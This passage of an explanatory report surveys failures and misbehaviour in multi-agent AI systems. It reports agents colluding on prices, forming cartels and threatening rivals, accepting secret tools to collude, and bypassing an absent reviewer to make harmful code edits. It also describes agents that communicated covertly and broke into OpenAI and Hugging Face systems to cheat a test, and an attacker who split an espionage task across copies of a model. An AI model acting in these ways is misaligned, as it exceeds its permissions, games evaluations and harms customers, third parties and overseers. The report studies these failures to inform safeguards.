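Each delay was tested in only ten runs, and every agent's prompt gave it the same personality, very agreeable but anxious and careless. So the exact shape of the curve may not carry over to other agents. But a designer who tests a system on one machine, where messages arrive almost instantly, should not assume that the agents will cooperate as much once they run on distant servers.

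### Stopping a failure without knowing its cause

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the mistaken trades accumulated, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion over the 45 minutes. If they grew evenly, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so an automatically enforced limit could have stopped the losses almost immediately.

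An automatic stop would have worked without anyone knowing what Power Peg was. But a limit can't distinguish a fault from an unusually busy morning, and it has to apply to the right quantity. Knight limited the prices of its orders but not the number its router could send, and the price limit did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. After the attack on The DAO, Buterin proposed a different kind of limit, advising developers not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts. This would reduce the losses from a bug without making one less likely.

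The pause in the Flash Crash also didn't depend on knowing the cause of the selling. The exchange's software stopped trading when a chain of automatic orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. An auction then set a new opening price. The pause gave buyers time to return, and it would have done so whether the selling came from a mutual fund or a manipulator. In June 2010, months before their staff published the main findings, regulators extended the idea to individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the new rules required exchanges to halt a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

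The timing suggests that the pause helped, although the buyers might have come back anyway. A pause can't by itself fix an underlying fault. The mutual fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when the E-mini reopened, and the market coped. At Knight, however, a five-second pause would only have postponed the next mistaken order. The DAO's 27-day wait was useful because people had a plan to carry out in the meantime.

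Machine checks can be more selective than limits because they compare what a system does with what it should do. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Such a check would have found the mismatch without identifying the cause. It would also have needed the ability to stop the router, because an alert could have gone unread, as 97 e-mails did. For The DAO, a check could have tested whether any investor was able to withdraw more than her share.

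Somebody has to write these requirements, and the software, like the proof checker in the Fermat runs, can't check whether a requirement expresses what people wanted. In the delay experiment, a check for rule violations would have found none, because the rules allowed the agents to defect.

People who can reverse an outcome can act even when no one wrote the right requirement. To return the ether, Ethereum's users had to agree on who should own it, but they didn't need to know how the attacker had taken it. Their first plan, however, contained a new mistake. Miners, who run the computers that add transactions to the ledger, would have refused any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Two days before the plan was due to start, Hacking Distributed described how it would expose miners to attack. Miners would have had to run a transaction to find out whether to refuse it,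 and would have earned nothing for refusing, so an attacker could have overwhelmed them with work for free.

Reversing a change is also risky when people don't know what they are returning to. Knight's staff presumably removed the new code because it was the most recent change, which is a common first step, but the older version was the dangerous one. Engineers who run language models could make the same mistake. If they delete the context resets because Opus 4.5 doesn't need them, and later switch back to Sonnet 4.5 over an unrelated fault, their agents will start finishing tasks too early again. They can avoid this if whoever deletes the resets leaves a note explaining their purpose.

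## Cooperation that nobody designed

The failures in the last section came from systems that stopped working as their designers intended. Agents can also cooperate very well where their designers expected them to compete or work alone.

Competition between shops depends on each having a reason to undercut the others. Suppose four shops pay $10 wholesale for the same item, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheapest, splitting evenly if prices are equal. If all four charge $15, each earns $125 a day. A shop that charges a cent less gets all the customers and earns $499. The others have the same incentive, so the price should fall until it is close to $10.

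But the shops compete again the next day. If the others answer the cut by dropping to $10 and staying there, the undercutter has gained $374 once and loses $125 on every later day, so after three of those days it is worse off. A shop that foresees this will keep its price where it is, without any agreement. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can reach prices above the competitive level by trial and error, without communicating.

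Language models collude much faster. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran in 2026, three to eight agents sold goods they had all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings, which let customers compare prices but also showed sellers immediately who had cut theirs.

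Shops that compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, just above $10, so matching prices alone would not prove collusion. The price level distinguishes collusion from competition. Anthropic judged both versions collusive but does not report the prices or the number of runs, so it is unclear how much buyers would have overpaid.

Training affects this behaviour too. In Vending-Bench Arena, where models run competing vending businesses, Claude began to form illegal cartels, lie and threaten rivals after Anthropic introduced new training. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic traced this to business-specific training and training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

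### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept a way to collude if offered one, whereas the sellers had found their own. In one of the games, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and the next player can challenge them. The researchers offered an agent either a secret channel to one partner or secret hints for the two of them. The offer described the advantage as unfair to the other players, and the agent could refuse it without penalty.

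Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the offer described the same tools neutrally, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. As with the reworded auction, the models responded to a familiar label and often didn't recognize the same thing without it.

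An alliance needs two members, so one player's refusal can protect the others. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude turned it down. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

Four small models also continued to play using the tools. With the secret channel, colluding players in Liar's Bar challenged 31% of claims instead of 98%, and their average score per game tripled. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

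Deception is the point of Liar's Bar, and an agent may reasonably accept whatever the game's designer offers, which explains some of the results. When the offer no longer came from the designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only 52% of the time, but most models' acceptance rates hardly changed. Warning the agents of ethical concerns had a larger effect, reducing acceptance among the larger models to between 0 and 16%.

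Collusion is harder to recognise among agents that are supposed to cooperate, since two agents talking privately may only be dividing up the work. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) simulated hospitals transferring patients, programmers sharing out tasks and coworkers scheduling meetings. They gave two agents in each group a secret channel. To measure collusion in actions, they calculated how much more each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice, and checked whether this missed gain was smaller for the pair than for the other agents. Another model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for collusion.

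| What the pair received | Models whose pairs gained an advantage | Models whose rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Instructions to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Any advantage counted, however small, so about half the models would show one even if the channel made no difference. Nineteen coin tosses give 11 or more heads about a third of the time, but 15 or more only about 1% of the time. These counts are good evidence that models will collude when told to and weak evidence that they do so unprompted. In one unprompted message, an agent merely suggested that its partner take a different job so that they could "avoid duplicates". As Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge, the channel also gave the pair more chance to communicate. Giving other pairs an extra channel that everybody could read would separate that benefit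 from the effect of secrecy.

An agent's position in the system also mattered. Pairs that included the agent in charge of a hospital's supplies reliably achieved their assigned goal, while pairs from ordinary departments often failed. Auditing the secret channel reduced collusion, and checking agents' claims limited the spread of false information.

### Favours that bypass the reviewer

Colluding agents expect to gain something, but agents also break procedure when they gain nothing. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (October 2026), Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein put two agents to work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Suppose one agent, Alice, needs a change to a file that the other, Bob, owns. Both have instructions to send such requests to a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't break other teams' programs. Then the reviewer becomes unavailable. The platform stops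 Alice from editing the file, but Bob can still edit it for her.

Choudhury and colleagues call such an edit a favour. Some tasks were traps, where the obvious change would break an absent team's program even though a safe alternative existed. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the experiment, which used different practice tasks before the reviewer disappeared.

| Model | Tasks with a favour (%) | Favours on trap tasks that did harm (%) |
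|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 67–70 | 25–50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42–60 | 52–70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34–43 | 43–75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0–1 |

Bob volunteered more than half of these favours. Alice had asked only the reviewer, but Bob saw the request in their shared channel and acted on it himself. Claude had shown restraint in the first test, but in a second test with real open-source projects it did favours on 89% of tasks, the most of any model.

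Choudhury and colleagues then changed the rules and the infrastructure for GPT-6 Luna, which did favours on 86% of tasks in this part of the study. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced this to 61%. Alice obeyed, but Bob kept volunteering. Removing the shared channel reduced it to 20%. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required eliminated favours. But Alice could almost never finish without Bob's change, so her work had to wait for the reviewer.

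The number of turns also mattered. Bob normally had 15 turns for each task. With eight, he did favours on 43% of tasks, and with four he did none. When explicitly instructed to do favours, he did them on 87% of tasks even with four turns, so he was still able to help.

Other changes were meant to make favours safer without stopping them. These runs contained only trap tasks. The last column is the product of the other two.

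| Change | Favours per 100 tasks | Harmful share (%) | Harmful favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| Penalty for harm | 71 | 24 | 17 |
| Report of errors and recent edits | 83 | 26 | 21 |
| Report of the exact edit at fault | 87 | 21 | 18 |

The penalty and the exact report prevented about the same amount of harm, but Bob helped more often when the report was used. The report is therefore the better choice if somebody can produce it, which requires knowing who depends on each file and having tests for their programs.

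A designer could defend Bob, who changed only files he owned and did so to help a colleague. The weakness was in the infrastructure, where his permissions let him change anything in his files even though the procedure allowed only some changes. This mismatch did no harm as long as the reviewer was there.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were meant to work separately, but many communicated through a message board they had set up, divided the work, and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says no human directed these actions.

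The agents cooperated competently but misunderstood what they needed. Most already had the answer to their task, but they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. Their work at Hugging Face had no effect on their scores. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code there and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO", as if a fellow agent could authorise it. Others read the board and refused to take part.

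People at OpenAI had some of the relevant knowledge but had not put it together, much as at Knight Capital. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know what the board meant. They erased it by accident while rebuilding a server, and the agents set up another board.

The cause is more disputed than the events. OpenAI emphasises cheating to obtain rewards and a failure to give up on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* objects that cheating can't explain why some agents gave up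 their own reward to help others. It suggests that training had rewarded the group's success and so taught agents to make sacrifices for it.

Both explanations involve cooperative training, but they predict different behaviour once an agent has finished its task. An agent that uses others only to raise its own score should stop helping at that point. The post reports that a few agents kept helping, which favours the post's explanation for those agents.

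It is also unclear how much the agents corrupted one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Researchers could test this by showing an empty board to half of the agents that find one.

The outside investigation was too narrow to settle the question. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the first message dates from a training run in May. Before the reports came out, METR had asked for much wider access, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. That access would let investigators rerun the models, search the training data, and remove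 parts of it to see whether the behaviour changed.

The harness and instructions clearly mattered. OpenAI ran these tests without the protections its customers get and without its monitoring software, which the Cooperative AI Foundation says OpenAI disabled intentionally. In later tests, the customer version of the harness and instructions could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI changed both together, so this figure doesn't show which of them restrained the model.

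### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A test of a single agent shows how it behaves in the surroundings the testers chose, but other agents change those surroundings. They can supply missing information, make a request look legitimate, or alter what an action will lead to. They can also divide a task until no part of it looks wrong, so an agent that would refuse the whole task may still do one part. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used one copy of Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking jobs for other copies.

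Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a similar result about corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or ask the marketing manager. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

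Consider one agent alone. It expects its campaign to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve. Asking lets the manager stop a bad campaign but risks her stopping a good one. Agrawal and colleagues show that asking is at least as good as the alternatives when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where a larger β means a less reliable manager. In the example, σ and β are both 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48, so it asks.

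Each also expects the other's campaign to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the company gives 40% of the budget to the first and 60% to the second, and the result is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are what the campaigns would be worth alone. Suppose agent 2 launches. Agent 1 then decides only whether to move 40% of the budget to its own campaign, which changes the result by 0.4(*u*₁ − *u*₂). It expects to gain 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance of that gain is 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, so the limit for asking is 0.16. The expected gain is well above that, so agent 1 launches without asking. The same calculation for agent 2 gives an expected gain of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36.

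| Agent | Other agent | Launch | Ask | Scrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scraps its campaign | 0.48 | **0.49** | 0 |
| 1 | launches | **−0.10** | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| 2 | scraps its campaign | 0.48 | **0.49** | 0 |
| 2 | launches | **0.10** | 0.03 | −0.48 |

Each agent would ask the manager if it were the only agent, but with two agents the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to launch. Both receive whatever the company earns, so they have no conflict of interest. They disagree only about which campaign is better, and each launches its own so that the manager can't choose only the other one.

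An agreement to ask would not hold here, because if agent 2 asks, agent 1 expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from asking. In an earlier version of the paper, two countries' cyber-defence systems each get 6 points if both wait for approval and 3 if both act, and a system that acts while the other waits gets 4. Each system then does best by waiting if the other waits, so both would wait if they trusted each other's promise to do so.

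The theorem depends on the manager being fallible. If the manager never made mistakes, asking would always be at least as good as launching. The theorem also depends on how the campaigns affect each other. With separate budgets, the result is *u*₁ + *u*₂, and launching the first campaign adds *u*₁ whatever happens to the second. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility then carries over to groups of any size. But a small interaction can undo this. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5.

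### Organisations and copies

The agents in the advertising example disagree, but a group can also behave worse when its members work together smoothly. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with simulated organisations on consultancy and software tasks. On average, the organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, even when each member was individually aligned with ethical aims. For example, organisations designed article recommendation systems that attracted more views but promoted more misinformation. Human raters also found the organisations' proposals less ethical.

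Single agents refused harmful tasks more often than organisations of agents did, and what they did produce was less harmful. In an organisation, one agent produced a first proposal and others with different specialities improved it. An agent asked to improve the marketing of a plan may not reconsider whether the plan should exist. Another possible explanation is that every round of improvement makes a proposal more effective at its stated goal, whoever does the improving. If so, a single agent that revised its own work as many times should produce equally harmful proposals.

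Adding members to a group gives less protection when they are copies of one model. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous plans. Three reviewers with unrelated blind spots would together miss 0.1%, while three with identical blind spots would still miss 10%. Anthropic's agents were often very similar. When 30 copies of a model started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once. Similarity lets two CliqueBots cooperate, but it didn't stop these agents from defecting together.

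Similar choices can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and without another way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Each agent had a reason to ask more often, but this stopped working when all of them did it.

These agents had nearly identical instructions and histories, so they were probably more similar to each other than agents in ordinary use are. Anthropic still expects agents in the same situation to act more alike than people would. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from another family.

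### Designing markets, training agents or keeping them apart

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, argues for designing the infrastructure of an agent economy before agents form one by themselves. It classifies such economies by whether somebody planned them and by how freely they connect to the human economy. If nothing changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned economy closely connected to the human one. They propose auctions, shared goals for whole markets, and systems that establish who is accountable for an agent.

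Designers must foresee how agents will use each rule, which is difficult. Anthropic's sellers, for example, colluded by using a public price list, which seems to help buyers. Separating an agent economy from the human one would limit the damage from mistakes, but it would also remove much of the benefit, since an agent that can't spend real money can't buy someone a bicycle.

One argument for changing the agents rather than the rules is that rules will always have gaps. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. Anthropic says its models already know in the abstract that a source may have its own interests, but are not disposed to act on that knowledge unprompted. It wants training environments that develop such dispositions, as well as institutions redesigned for agents.

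But training has side effects. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that rewarding cooperation may make agents defer to a group, and that rewarding competition may teach them to exploit others. Agents rewarded for their apparent individual contributions may claim credit for others' work. Making agents harder to manipulate could also make them harder for people to correct. And a model that learns to refuse whatever is labelled unfair may still accept the same advantage when it is described differently.

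Keeping agents apart avoids these problems when it works. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly from each other and from the internet. This took a lot of engineering and delayed its research, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Isolation also has to withstand agents that are good at finding flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate the July agents too.

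The drawbacks of isolating agents depend on what the agents are for. Agents taking separate tests have no legitimate need to communicate. Programmers' agents that share a codebase need each other's help, so it is more practical to limit what each may edit and to report the damage they cause. Rival sellers can't be kept from seeing each other's prices unless customers are too, so somebody outside the market has to watch the prices and know roughly what they would be if the sellers were competing.
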